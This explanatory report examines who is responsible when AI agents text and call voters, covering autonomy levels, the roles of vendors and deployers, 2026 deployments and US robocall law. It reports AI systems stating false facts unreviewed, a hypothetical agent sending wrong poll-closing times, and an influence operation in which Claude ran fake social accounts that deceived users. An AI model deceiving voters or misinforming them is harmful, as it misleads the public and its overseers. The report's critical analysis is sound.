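# Who Is Responsible When AI Agents Conduct Political Outreach

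## AI outreach agents and the people behind their messages

Political campaigns in the United States have long contacted voters by phone, first through volunteers at phone banks and then, on a much larger scale since 2020, through text messages. In the 2026 elections, a growing number of campaigns handed part of this work to chatbots, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). An AI outreach agent is an AI system that writes political messages and sends them to voters without a person approving each one. It may also choose the recipients. Some of these messages will be false, break a law, or reach people who asked not to receive any more. Several companies and people contribute to each message, and it is often unclear which of them should be held responsible for a bad one.

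### How an outreach agent works

An AI outreach agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. A model alone cannot campaign because, as Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) point out in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, it has no memory and cannot start anything. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that feeds it information, stores what it will need later and carries out actions in the world. The person or group the agent acts for is its principal.

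IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual parts of an agent. In a campaign they would look roughly like this:

- instructions in plain language, which set out whom the agent speaks for, its tone and the subjects it should avoid;
- a knowledge base, meaning the documents the campaign supplies about its candidate, policies and events;
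- a voter list with names and telephone numbers, and often notes from earlier conversations;
- tools, which are functions the model can call to send a text, place a call or mark a number as opted out;
- controls that block certain actions or hold them for a person's approval, and a log of what the agent did.

The parts run in a loop, and no person has to be present at any step. Suppose a voter texts back to ask where the candidate stands on school funding. The software adds the question to the conversation so far, fetches passages on schools from the knowledge base, and passes everything to the model with the instructions. The model returns an answer and a request to use the texting tool. The software sends the text, logs it, and waits for the next reply. On a voice call, speech recognition turns the voter's words into text, and a synthetic voice reads out the answer.

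Convos, a commercial product, follows this pattern. According to its co-founder's description in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, clients supply candidate biographies, platforms and event details, and the agent sends short "starter texts", answers replies and stops when a voter opts out. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), the company's chief executive, Tom Carroll, promised replies within 30 seconds and in any language.

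A false statement can get into such a system in two ways. The knowledge base may contain a mistake, which the agent repeats to everyone who asks, or the model may make up a false statement even though the knowledge base is correct or silent on the point. Researchers call the second fault hallucination, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the faults that persist even in systems that do well on complex tasks. Vendors try to limit the problem by restricting the agent to the client's own material. Carroll described Convos this way in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The restriction probably makes invented facts rarer, but it doesn't correct errors in the client's material, and voters will always ask about things that material doesn't cover.

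### Four levels of autonomy

How much of this a person supervises varies a great deal. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to run without its user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For political messages what matters most is who settles the words, the recipients and the timing, and four levels are enough:

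1. The AI drafts and a person sends. A staff member reads every text before it goes out. This is a writing aid, and it falls outside the definition of an outreach agent.
2. A person sends the first message and the AI replies. Staff choose the opening words and the recipients, and the agent handles the conversation that follows.
3. The AI also chooses recipients and timing. Staff might set the topic and a weekly limit, while the agent works through the voter list in whatever order its data favour.
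4. The AI pursues a goal, such as raising support in a district, and decides the means. Staff may not know in advance what the messages will be about.

Most political texting with AI seems to sit at level two. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told Javaid that a human almost always writes and sends the first text. An agent that sends a starter text whose exact wording the client set is still at level two in substance, but an agent that composes its own opener for each voter has moved beyond it.

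Level four is close to what Lazar and Cuéllar call role-autonomy, a system's ability to choose its own tasks as well as perform them. They contrast it with task-autonomy, the ability to finish an assigned task without supervision. In September 2025, they expected near-future agents to have plenty of task-autonomy but only limited role-autonomy.

Autonomy is also separate from the range of actions open to an agent, which IMDA calls its action-space. An agent that can only send texts has a small action-space even if nobody supervises it. With a calling tool, the same agent can do more, and cause more damage, at the same level of autonomy. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents persuading voters by phone were still to come (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

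A campaign could have a person approve every message its AI agent sends. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require approval, along with making payments and permanently deleting data. But IMDA also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and a campaign that checked each reply would lose the 30-second answers it was paying for. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is, so even a very capable agent can be designed to stop and ask before each step. If they are right, then whenever a message goes out unread, someone has decided to let messages of that kind go out unread.

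### Developer, vendor, deployer, carrier

That somebody may work for any of several organisations.

The developer trains the underlying model and decides what it learns from, which requests it should refuse, and what the terms of use forbid. How much the developer can see afterwards depends on how it releases the model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer could in principle inspect their prompts and the model's answers, although it has no particular reason to know local details such as when the polls close in a given county. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy elsewhere without the developer seeing the prompts or answers.

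The vendor builds an outreach product on a model and rents it to campaigns. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and decides whether and when a person must review a message before it is sent. Since it usually keeps the logs, it is also best placed to read every conversation. The vendor and the model's developer are probably different companies in most cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The index leaves out single-purpose products such as campaign texting tools, so the evidence is indirect, but a small texting company is even less likely than the makers of those agents to train its own large model.

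The deployer is the campaign, consultant, outside group or private person that uses the agent to contact voters. It supplies the goal, the voter list and the facts, and it can stop using the agent. Its view of the agent depends on what the vendor chooses to show. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control, and advises organisations to set out each side's obligations in a contract and ask for logs of the agent's actions.

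The last party is the carrier, the telephone company that puts the call or text onto the network. It sees phone numbers and traffic volumes and can block what looks like spam, but it has no part in writing the messages.

Voters see less than any of these companies. They get a telephone number, perhaps a name, and often no sign that a machine is writing. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI. Voters may also attribute a message to someone outside the chain. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts deployed a Convos assistant that texted voters in support of one candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor's campaign neither supplied nor deployed the assistant, and its spokesperson told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control what outside groups do. A voter who got a wrong answer from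 the assistant might well have blamed Taylor anyway.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of managing agents among model developers, agent builders, deployers and cloud platforms. To make an agent's actions traceable, for example, it proposes that the model developer document the model's origin, the agent's builder issue its credentials and the deployer keep those credentials up to date. It concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable. A single actor can still be responsible when an agent fails, because even if it takes four organisations to prevent every failure, one of them may still have been careless in a particular case. IMDA states more directly that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.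 The two documents are not independent, since IMDA staff helped to coordinate the Consensus, and neither is law.

### Liability, blame and the duty to put things right

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes responsibility as overlapping with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. It can concern who was at fault in the past or what somebody ought to do in the future. An older version of the entry starts from four senses distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role-responsibility covers the duties that go with a position. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Liability-responsibility means being open to punishment or to a demand for payment, and capacity-responsibility means having the mental abilities a person needs to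 be fairly held responsible.

It helps to separate three questions about an agent's messages. One is who is liable, meaning who can be legally required to pay, stop or face punishment. Someone can be liable without being morally to blame. Under vicarious liability, for instance, an employer may owe compensation for a wrong that an employee committed at work, even though the employer did nothing wrong itself.

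Moral blame is harder to establish. Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if they could have acted otherwise (the control condition) and knew or should have known what would follow (the knowledge condition). Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and no person meets both conditions.

The duty to explain what happened and put it right can fall on people who did nothing wrong, simply because they hold the records or have the voters' phone numbers.

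A 2022 error that did not involve an AI agent shows how the three can separate. Movement Labs, a company that sends political texts for progressive groups, gave voters in five states wrong information about where to vote. It had included drop-box locations when it meant to list only in-person early voting sites, and its texts did not make clear that they were about early voting. The company blamed the difficulty of matching polling-place data from several sources to the voter file. It took "full responsibility", according to The Hill's *Company says text messages with false voting information sent in error*, and contacted the recipients again. Black Voters Matter, one of its clients, said it had not endorsed the texts, but apologised for the confusion and described steps to correct it. Voto Latino, another client, attributed the error to the vendor's database, worked to reach the affected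 voters and suspended its campaigns with the firm, as KCUR (2022) reported. Both clients blamed the vendor but accepted that they had something to put right. None of these statements settled who was legally liable.

A correction can also fail because it never reaches the people who got the original message. In October 2024 a group called AllVote texted thousands of Pennsylvanians that records showed they had voted, leaving out the words "in 2022". A spokesperson told CNN (2024) that staff working long hours had made a copy-editing error and that an apology had followed, although people who had replied STOP or marked the first text as spam may never have received it. An AI agent that honours opt-outs would have the same problem, because the voters whom a bad message annoys most are the hardest to reach with a correction.

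### The polling-hours case

Movement Labs could blame badly matched data, and AllVote could blame a tired copy editor. In the hypothetical polling-hours case, there is no such person to blame.

A political committee hires a vendor whose outreach agent runs on a developer's model. The committee uploads its voter list and a file about its candidates, and gives the agent one goal, to raise turnout among its supporters. The agent works at level four, so it chooses which voters to contact, when, through which channel and in what words. On the day before the election, it texts 4,000 voters and phones another 1,000 with a synthetic voice. Every message says that the polls close at 9 p.m., but they actually close at 8.

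The model produced the wrong time while composing a reminder. The time was in neither the committee's file nor the vendor's instructions, and nobody read the message before it went out. The committee had approved the goal but never asked to see the texts. The vendor's software logged each message, but no employee opened the log. The requests passed through the developer's servers among a great many others, and the carrier delivered the calls and texts as it would any customer's. Nobody wanted the error, which hurt the committee's own supporters. Some arrived at half past eight and found the doors locked, and the committee learned of the mistake from their complaints.

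Anyone who builds or rents such a system in 2026 has had ample warning that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but nobody knew that this model would tell these voters this particular falsehood on that day. Much of the disagreement over who is to blame is about whether knowing the general risk is enough to make someone responsible.

In a variant of the case, an unpaid volunteer unknown to any campaign acts alone, without a committee or vendor. She installs an open-source agent program on her home computer, connects it to a developer's model and to a calling and texting service, loads a voter list, and types in the same goal. The agent sends the same 5,000 messages with the same wrong time. The tools for this are within an amateur's reach. Casper and colleagues report that OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source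 projects in history. They also note that when agents run outside the developer's control, the deployer in practice controls what they can do. Here the deployer is one volunteer who has no contract with anybody, has no colleague to check her settings, and may never have opened the log.

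## What campaigns had AI agents do in the 2026 elections

The committee in the polling-hours case gave its agent a goal and let it decide the rest. The campaigns that have talked publicly about their agents kept more control. They usually chose which voters to contact and supplied the facts, and the agent carried on the conversations.

This division of labour predates the 2026 products. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, had an AI caller named Ashley phone likely primary voters. Ordinary robocalls play a recording or offer a menu, but Ashley composed its answers during the call, according to an Associated Press report carried by iNFOnews. It disclosed that it was an AI and was recording the conversation. The start-ups Civox and Conversation Labs built it from more than 20 AI models. They declined to say whether these included models from OpenAI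 or other companies whose rules restricted political campaigning, so a voter whom Ashley misled could hardly have found out which developer's model was at fault.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023) reports that Daniels's staff could read transcripts and contact voters afterwards, and that Ashley offered a follow-up from a real person when it had no answer. That offer helps only if the system detects that it lacks an answer. In a demonstration, Ashley answered a question about snacks by calling Cheetos "both delicious and health-conscious". Because it had produced an answer, the offer of a follow-up didn't apply. Civox's chief executive, Ilya Mouzykantskii, replied that the company had tested Ashley far more on politics than on nutrition. Polling hours fall somewhere between those two topics, since voters ask about them but they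 aren't part of any candidate's platform.

### The Wisconsin assistant

The best-documented deployment of 2026 is the Convos assistant that Defend Our Courts used in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 had responded, a reply rate of about 0.9%. Deseret News (2026) reported similar figures and said the effort took less than three weeks.

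People made the main decisions. Joe Bachman, a co-founder of Defend Our Courts, turned to Convos after seeing that most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the election. (Daniels's spokesperson when Ashley was making its calls was also named Joe Bachman, and was presumably the same man.) The group picked the candidate, supplied the data and aimed the texts at "undecided" voters, although it is unclear who classified them as undecided or how. One text, from "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions", invited questions about Chris Taylor's record.

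Once a voter replied, the assistant chose the words. Convos's software also decides whether a voter has asked for the texts to stop. Andrew Missey, the company's other co-founder, told Campaigns & Elections that the system can recognise such requests from context. This is easier for voters than requiring the word STOP, but they may receive unwanted messages if the software misreads their replies.

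Convos trained the assistant on Taylor's voting history and policy positions and, according to Deseret News, on "election details voters asked about". So an assistant built to win votes for Taylor was also answering practical questions about the election. The wrong closing time in the polling-hours case could therefore come from an agent at level two as well as one at level four. A level-two agent never chooses a recipient, but it could give the same wrong time to everyone who asks. Far fewer people would get it. In Wisconsin, 1.1 million people received a text, and at most the 10,000 or so who replied could have been given the wrong time.

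Neither outlet reported that the assistant gave a false answer. This is weak evidence that it gave none, because Convos and its client probably have the full record of the conversations, and a voter who got a wrong answer may never find out.

### Counting the conversations

Other vendors claim larger numbers. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told Javaid in July 2026 that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said 5 to 10% of people respond, 10 to 20% of those go on for ten or more texts, and some talk to the agent for hours.

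These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 2.5 million texts had all gone to different people, 125,000 to 250,000 would have replied, several times the number of conversations Santalucia claimed. He may be counting only the longer exchanges, since 10 to 20% of the people who replied would be 12,500 to 50,000. Or the 2.5 million may include the agent's own replies and repeat texts to the same voters.

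The figures for IONCandidate have a similar problem. IONCandidate, launched in June 2026, combines an AI system from the company aKillion with the texting network of another company, Subtext. In the launch announcement, Subtext described a campaign that sent nearly 71,000 texts and got a 2% response rate, which would be about 1,400 people. Subtext also said that nearly 14% of those who "engaged" became donors, making 115 contributions. But 115 is 14% of about 820, so "engaged" must mean something narrower than "responded". The announcement also cites click and unsubscribe rates from email as evidence for texting.

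All these numbers come from companies selling the product or, in Wisconsin, from a client. They're reliable enough to show that agents held many thousands of conversations with voters, but not to compare products.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to read the logs. If Vector held 25,000 conversations of ten texts each and its agent wrote half of the texts, the agent wrote 125,000 messages. Reading one every ten seconds would take one person about 350 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. A firm could reasonably do that over half a year, and reading a sample would take much less time, though the true total could be much higher if many conversations ran long. The volume alone therefore doesn't excuse a vendor or campaign that never looks at the logs.

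The number of campaigns using such agents is unknown. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, hoped for more than 100 in 2026, and was about halfway to that goal by July. Vendors told Javaid that their clients prefer not to go public. Santalucia said candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and admitted that nobody knows yet how the public will respond to the tool.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, was one of the few candidates to openly discuss using AI chatbots to text voters. He told CBS News in October 2026 that he was "personally pretty against AI" and that using them was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. These chatbots record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Parsi evidently thought hard about whether to use one, and a candidate can answer for that choice even if he never sees any of the replies.

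### "No manual oversight", with a human on call

The IONCandidate announcement makes two claims about human supervision that seem to conflict. Subtext promises a candidate persona "requiring no staff training or manual oversight". It also says the system answers immediately in the candidate's voice and passes "sensitive or complex" conversations to a human staffer when needed.

Both can be true if "no manual oversight" means that staff deal only with exceptions and don't have to read ordinary replies. Convos seems to work similarly. When it was called PubSent, it tagged every reply for sentiment, topic and level of support so that a campaign would "know exactly who needs a human follow up", according to *The Impact*, a newsletter from MFStrategies, one of its marketing partners.

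The weakness of this arrangement is that the software selects which conversations a person sees. It may well be good at detecting an angry voter or a question about abortion, but if it gives a confident wrong answer to a simple, neutral question about when the polls close, nothing triggers a handover. A handover rule of this kind would probably have made no difference in the polling-hours case.

It could also obscure who is to blame. A campaign could say it bought the product because the vendor said it needed no oversight. The vendor could answer that its system sends difficult conversations to staff, and that the campaign should have had someone ready to take them. Subtext lists relocated polling sites among the reasons campaigns have so little time to inform voters in 2026, so it should expect voters to ask its agent where and when to vote.

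Subtext's announcement leaves it unclear who picks the recipients. Every exchange goes into the voter's file and helps build audience segments, and the targeting supposedly improves with each conversation. IONCandidate is still at level two if staff look at the segments and decide whom to text next, but it has reached level three if the software acts on the segments by itself.

### Letters that nobody checked

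In 2026, one campaign had AI write the entire first message to voters, with a different one for each. David Kloiber, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Kentucky, sent tens of thousands of personalised letters to Democratic voters. According to Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands*, he and a friend, Tom Szczygielski, gathered details about each voter from voter files and web searches, replaced the names with numbers, and passed the result to an app they had built with OpenClaw. The app wrote each letter in Kloiber's style and tied it to one of a handful of bills he planned to introduce. Another program then put the names back in.

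Kloiber wrote a code of conduct for the app that stressed truthfulness, voter protection, human authority and care with data. He also said that they could tell the app to go back and check letters for hallucinations. But neither man read every letter, and some were wrong. Mike McKinley, a school employee, posted that his letter thanked his wife for her service as a nurse, though she had never been one.

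These were paper letters, so people must at least have arranged the mailing, and the recipients were voters of Kloiber's own party whom his campaign had presumably selected. The project still went beyond level two in its wording, because no person wrote or read the opening that a particular voter got. It is also the closest real parallel to the volunteer in the variant of the polling-hours case. Kloiber and Szczygielski worked mostly on a custom-built computer with a gaming graphics card. Generating the letters cost about $500 in energy, and the whole mailing cost just under $50,000.

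Unlike the volunteer, Kloiber signed his letters and claimed the text as his own. "This is me writing them a letter with the help of these tools," he told the Lexington Herald-Leader, which first ran the story. If that is right, Kloiber himself thanked Mrs McKinley for her nursing. His position has the merit of leaving no gap in responsibility, because whoever signs the letters answers for them, even if he hasn't read them. But that position is easy to take when the worst outcome is an irritated voter, and he might have been slower to claim a letter that gave the wrong election date.

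Kloiber and Szczygielski now sell AI personalisation to political campaigns through their company, Overton Blue. They present it in a sponsored post in Campaigns & Elections, *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*. Their customers will presumably sign letters that Overton Blue's software wrote, so the signer will no longer be the person who built the system.

### Should voters be told?

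Kloiber and Szczygielski discussed adding a note that AI had generated the letters but decided against it. Kloiber said that they weren't trying to deceive anyone and were glad people could easily tell. One recipient found her letter, a page of praise for her translations of Euripides, "instantly recognizable" as AI work, but a short text message offers far fewer clues.

Companies that sell conventional political texting have attacked the new products. Josh Justice, chief executive of Peerly, told Javaid that he doesn't think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He accepts AI for analysing data or guiding volunteers, and he thinks a campaign that uses a persuasive bot should reveal it immediately. In his view, a disclaimer would make things "a lot better", but it would defeat the original purpose of this kind of texting, which was to put people in touch with each other.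 Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries more that a chatbot may give false information, or that a hostile user can lead it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men have a commercial reason to dislike the competition, but Ashley's answer about snacks and the letter to the McKinleys show that Rifkin's worry about false information is sound.

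The vendors' public replies deal mostly with deception. Missey told Campaigns & Elections that Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI in the first text, and that some people are more willing to ask questions and have longer conversations when they know they are texting an AI. He called this evidence anecdotal and acknowledged that other recipients are reluctant to talk to an AI. His co-founder Tom Carroll went further in Deseret News, arguing that personalised outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI instead of volunteers. He also called Convos "just as much a tool for the voter", because anyone who gets a text can reply with a question at any time during the campaign and get an immediate answer.

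None of this does much to answer Rifkin. A voter who knows she is texting with a machine may be more careful about what she believes, but the label doesn't make the answers more accurate, and being able to ask at any hour helps little if the answer is wrong. The vendors' two safeguards, approved material and a handover to staff, can both fail to catch an invented fact that sounds plausible.

Encouraging disclosure also leaves the choice with the client, except in states such as California and North Dakota, which require campaigns to identify a virtual assistant in the first message. The Wisconsin text said "virtual assistant", which most people would probably take to mean a machine. IONCandidate answers in the candidate's voice, and Subtext doesn't mention telling voters that the candidate isn't the one typing. If a campaign hides that a machine is writing, people have decided to mislead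 voters about who is writing to them, whatever the agent says later.

### Covert accounts

Some operators hide their use of AI because their operations depend on concealing it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an influence operation had used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote comments to suit each invented person and decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The operators controlled which political positions the accounts promoted, following their clients' interests.

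The operation used social media accounts rather than texts to a list of registered voters, so it only partly matches campaign outreach. Still, a commercial operator let a model decide both timing and targets, and the real people it reached didn't know. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the operation, which shows that a developer can sometimes detect misuse and act on it. But one customer running a hundred invented personalities is easier to notice than one wrong digit in a turnout reminder, so Anthropic's success here doesn't suggest that a developer would have caught the error in the polling-hours case.

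### How far up the scale

Level two is well documented. Ashley, Vector's texting and the Wisconsin assistant all seem to belong there, although Vector's placement is based partly on strategist Eric Wilson's remark that people almost always write and send the first text.

The evidence for level three is patchier. The influence operation reached it on social media. Kloiber's app had some of level three's freedom because it composed every opening, but it probably didn't choose the recipients. IONCandidate might qualify, depending on who acts on its audience segments.

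No published account shows a campaign using an agent at level four, where the agent is given a goal and chooses its own means. The polling-hours case therefore goes beyond known practice, though its central event, a false statement that no person wrote or read, has already happened in Kentucky. The lack of a public example doesn't prove that nobody tried it in 2026. Most of what is known comes from vendors, whose clients often want to stay anonymous, and some press coverage after the vote was about other uses of AI. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), for example, covered advertising. A private person running an agent at home might be the only one who knew about it, since there would be no vendor to publish figures.

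## American call and text rules: who counts as the caller

The main American statute on automated calls and texts is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which Congress passed to stop machines from calling people who hadn't agreed to it. The TCPA regulates how callers reach people, whether or not the message is true. A committee that calls a voter's cellphone with a synthetic voice and without her consent owes her the same damages whether it gives her the right closing time for the polls or the wrong one. The TCPA is therefore an odd way to fight false messages, but it gives ordinary voters a simple way to sue over a call, and it has forced regulators and courts to decide which of the companies behind a call is the caller.

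### Consent, opt-outs and damages

The TCPA has separate rules for cellphones and home landlines. Nobody may call a cellphone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, or with an automatic telephone dialing system (an "autodialer"), unless the person called has given prior express consent or there is an emergency. Political calls are not exempt. On landlines the ban covers only artificial and prerecorded voices, and Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which interprets and enforces the TCPA, to make exceptions. In 1992 the FCC exempted noncommercial calls, including political ones. A campaign therefore needs consent to play a recorded message to a cellphone, but not to a landline.

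The landline exemption allows a caller no more than three calls to a line in any 30 days and requires the caller to keep a do-not-call list, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), a summary of the current dispute over these rules. The message must also identify the caller and, within two seconds of doing so, offer an automated way to opt out by voice or keypress. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire confirmed that the opt-out rule applies to political calls even when they need no consent.

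Consent to a political call doesn't have to be in writing. The FCC has long held that people who knowingly give out their number have agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise. A supporter who typed her number into a campaign's sign-up form has probably consented to that campaign's calls, but a voter whose number came from a commercial data file has not. People can withdraw consent in any reasonable way. The law firm Kelley Drye reported in January 2026 that the FCC had again postponed a rule that would make one request to stop apply to all of a caller's automated messages, whatever their subject.

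Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the defendant acted "willfully or knowingly", the court may award up to three times as much. A voter doesn't have to prove that she believed the message or lost her vote, because many courts treat the unwanted call as an injury in itself. Few people would go to court over $500, so the main threat to a campaign is a class action that combines thousands of calls.

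The FCC can also impose fines. In 2020 two conservative activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls that falsely warned voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*), charging $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls to cellphones.

### Are AI voices "artificial"?

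Congress wrote the TCPA's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" in 1991, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". The ruling came a few weeks after thousands of New Hampshire voters heard an imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC's consumer guide applies it to AI-generated voices in general, so a voice that imitates nobody also counts. *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the ruling more narrowly, as aimed at voice cloning. Cellphone calls from Ashley, the AI caller that phoned Pennsylvania voters two months before the ruling, would now need the recipients' consent.

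The cellphone rule bans the use of an artificial voice and has no exception for one that can answer questions. A vendor might object that an AI agent holding a conversation is closer to a human volunteer than to a recording. The objection has some appeal, since recorded calls are annoying partly because nobody is listening. But even the industry's allies seem to accept that the ban covers conversational AI. In August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth petitioned the FCC to let political callers use AI-generated voices without consent, which would be unnecessary if conversational AI were already lawful.

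### From DISH to the platform test

The cellphone rule applies to whoever "makes" a call and the landline rule to whoever "initiates" one. The TCPA defines neither word.

The FCC gave its main answer in 2013, in a ruling about DISH Network, a satellite television company whose outside retailers had used unlawful telemarketing. A person or company initiates a call, the FCC said, when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call". Having some minor role in the chain of events that leads to the call is generally not enough. But a company that doesn't initiate a call may still be vicariously liable for it, under the ordinary law of agency, in any of three ways:

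- Formal agency: the caller acts on the company's behalf and under its control.
- Apparent authority: the company's behaviour leads other people reasonably to believe that the caller acts for it.
- Ratification: the company learns about the calls afterwards and accepts their benefits.

The ruling refers to "sellers", but a political committee probably could not avoid liability by arguing that it sells nothing. In *Gomez v. Campbell-Ewald* (2014), a case about recruiting texts for the US Navy, a federal appeals court refused to limit vicarious liability to the merchant whose goods a message promotes.

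The test of who physically placed a call hardly changes when software chooses which number to call and when. The TCPA applies to persons, a term that covers companies but not programs, so a court would ask who ran the software that dialled. With a rented outreach agent, that is usually the vendor. It doesn't matter that no employee picked the number, because nobody picks individual numbers in an ordinary robocall campaign either.

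Agency is more complicated, partly because the word has two meanings here. An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, since only a person or an organisation can be one, so a committee's vicarious liability depends on its relationship with the vendor. The test is whether the committee had the right to control the vendor's work. A committee that can change the goal or stop the AI agent has kept that right, even if it leaves everything else to the vendor's software. Arguing that it gave few instructions might therefore help it less than pointing to a contract that required the vendor to call only people who had consented. A vendor that called anyone else would have exceeded its instructions, although the committee could still be liable if it knew about the calls and let them continue.

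In 2015 the FCC widened the first test to include anyone "so involved" in placing a call that they should count as an initiator, even if another party physically placed it. The FCC said it would consider all the circumstances, including whether the operator of a calling platform knowingly let clients use it for unlawful purposes.

The FCC applied this test to several phone apps, and its reasoning carries over well to AI agents. TextMe texted invitations to a user's friends only after the user chose the contacts and pressed a button to send them, so the FCC treated the user as the sender. Glide, a video messaging app, texted everyone in a user's contact list with little obvious control by the user, so the FCC treated the app's maker as the sender.

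The vendor of a level-two outreach agent, where campaign staff choose the recipients, resembles TextMe. At levels three and four, where the software chooses whom to contact and when, the vendor looks much more like Glide. The comparison is imperfect because Glide was advertising itself to its users' friends, while a committee wants its vendor to contact voters. But the 2015 test allows more than one initiator, so giving the software more autonomy strengthens the case against the vendor without freeing the committee from responsibility.

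The test also makes some excuses harder for a vendor to use. In *Cunningham v. Montes* (2019), which the New Hampshire court quotes, a federal judge in Wisconsin wrote that a provider of automatic dialling "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". Under the TCPA, a vendor needs to know whether people agreed to the calls. A vendor that never reads its logs can truthfully say that it didn't know its agent was giving the wrong closing time, but it still knows that its product phones people with a synthetic voice and whether it asks clients for proof of consent.

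Carriers are usually less likely to be liable, but being notified of fraudulent calls can change that. The New Hampshire court also cites a Florida case in which the judge let a claim proceed against Smartbiz Telecom, which had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls and kept connecting them. A carrier that has received no complaints about a campaign is in a much better position.

It is less clear whether the developer counts as the caller. When an agent phones a voter, the model that selects the number and the time may well run on the developer's servers. But the vendor's software places the call, and the developer has no particular reason to know whether the voter consented. A court would probably find that the developer plays only a minor role. That could change if a developer sold its own calling agent with the telephone connection included.

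### Why the same message is lawful as a text

Most AI outreach happens by text. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023) that the TCPA's ban on prerecorded voices doesn't cover ordinary text messages, because they contain no audio. A political text therefore needs consent under the TCPA only if the sender uses an autodialer.

The TCPA defines an autodialer as equipment that stores or produces telephone numbers with "a random or sequential number generator" and then dials them, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). For years, callers and consumers disagreed about whether equipment needed such a generator to qualify. If storing and dialing numbers were enough, nearly every mass-texting system would be an autodialer.

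In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an autodialer must use a random or sequential generator to store or produce phone numbers. Noah Duguid had received texts about attempts to log in to a Facebook account, although he said he had never had one. Facebook had sent them to a stored number. A footnote gave plaintiffs a further argument by suggesting that an autodialer might use a random generator to decide the order in which it calls numbers from an existing list. Appeals courts have mostly rejected that argument. In *Beal v. Outfield Brew House* (2022), one held that software picking recipients at random from a customer database is not an autodialer, and in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), another said that the system must generate the telephone numbers themselves.

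An AI agent working from a voter list is almost certainly not an autodialer, because it doesn't generate the phone numbers, even though it may pick the recipients, write each text and decide when to send it.

Before *Duguid*, campaigns had relied on a different defence for peer-to-peer texting, which was that a person sent each message. Volunteers or paid staff clicked "send", often thousands of times a day. In June 2020 the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau ruled that a platform isn't an autodialer if a person must actively send each text, however many go out. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, and others asked the full FCC to overturn this. Nearly six years later, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions* (2026) dismissed their challenge along with others. *FCC Dismisses 11 TCPA-related Petitions* (2026), from the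 legal news site TCPAWorld, said that *Duguid* had "largely overshadowed" the texting rules in question.

AI texting would fail the 2020 test because no one clicks to send the texts. After *Duguid*, that no longer matters as long as the numbers come from a list. Campaigns had people click partly as a legal precaution, and they could then replace those people with a chatbot and keep the same legal status.

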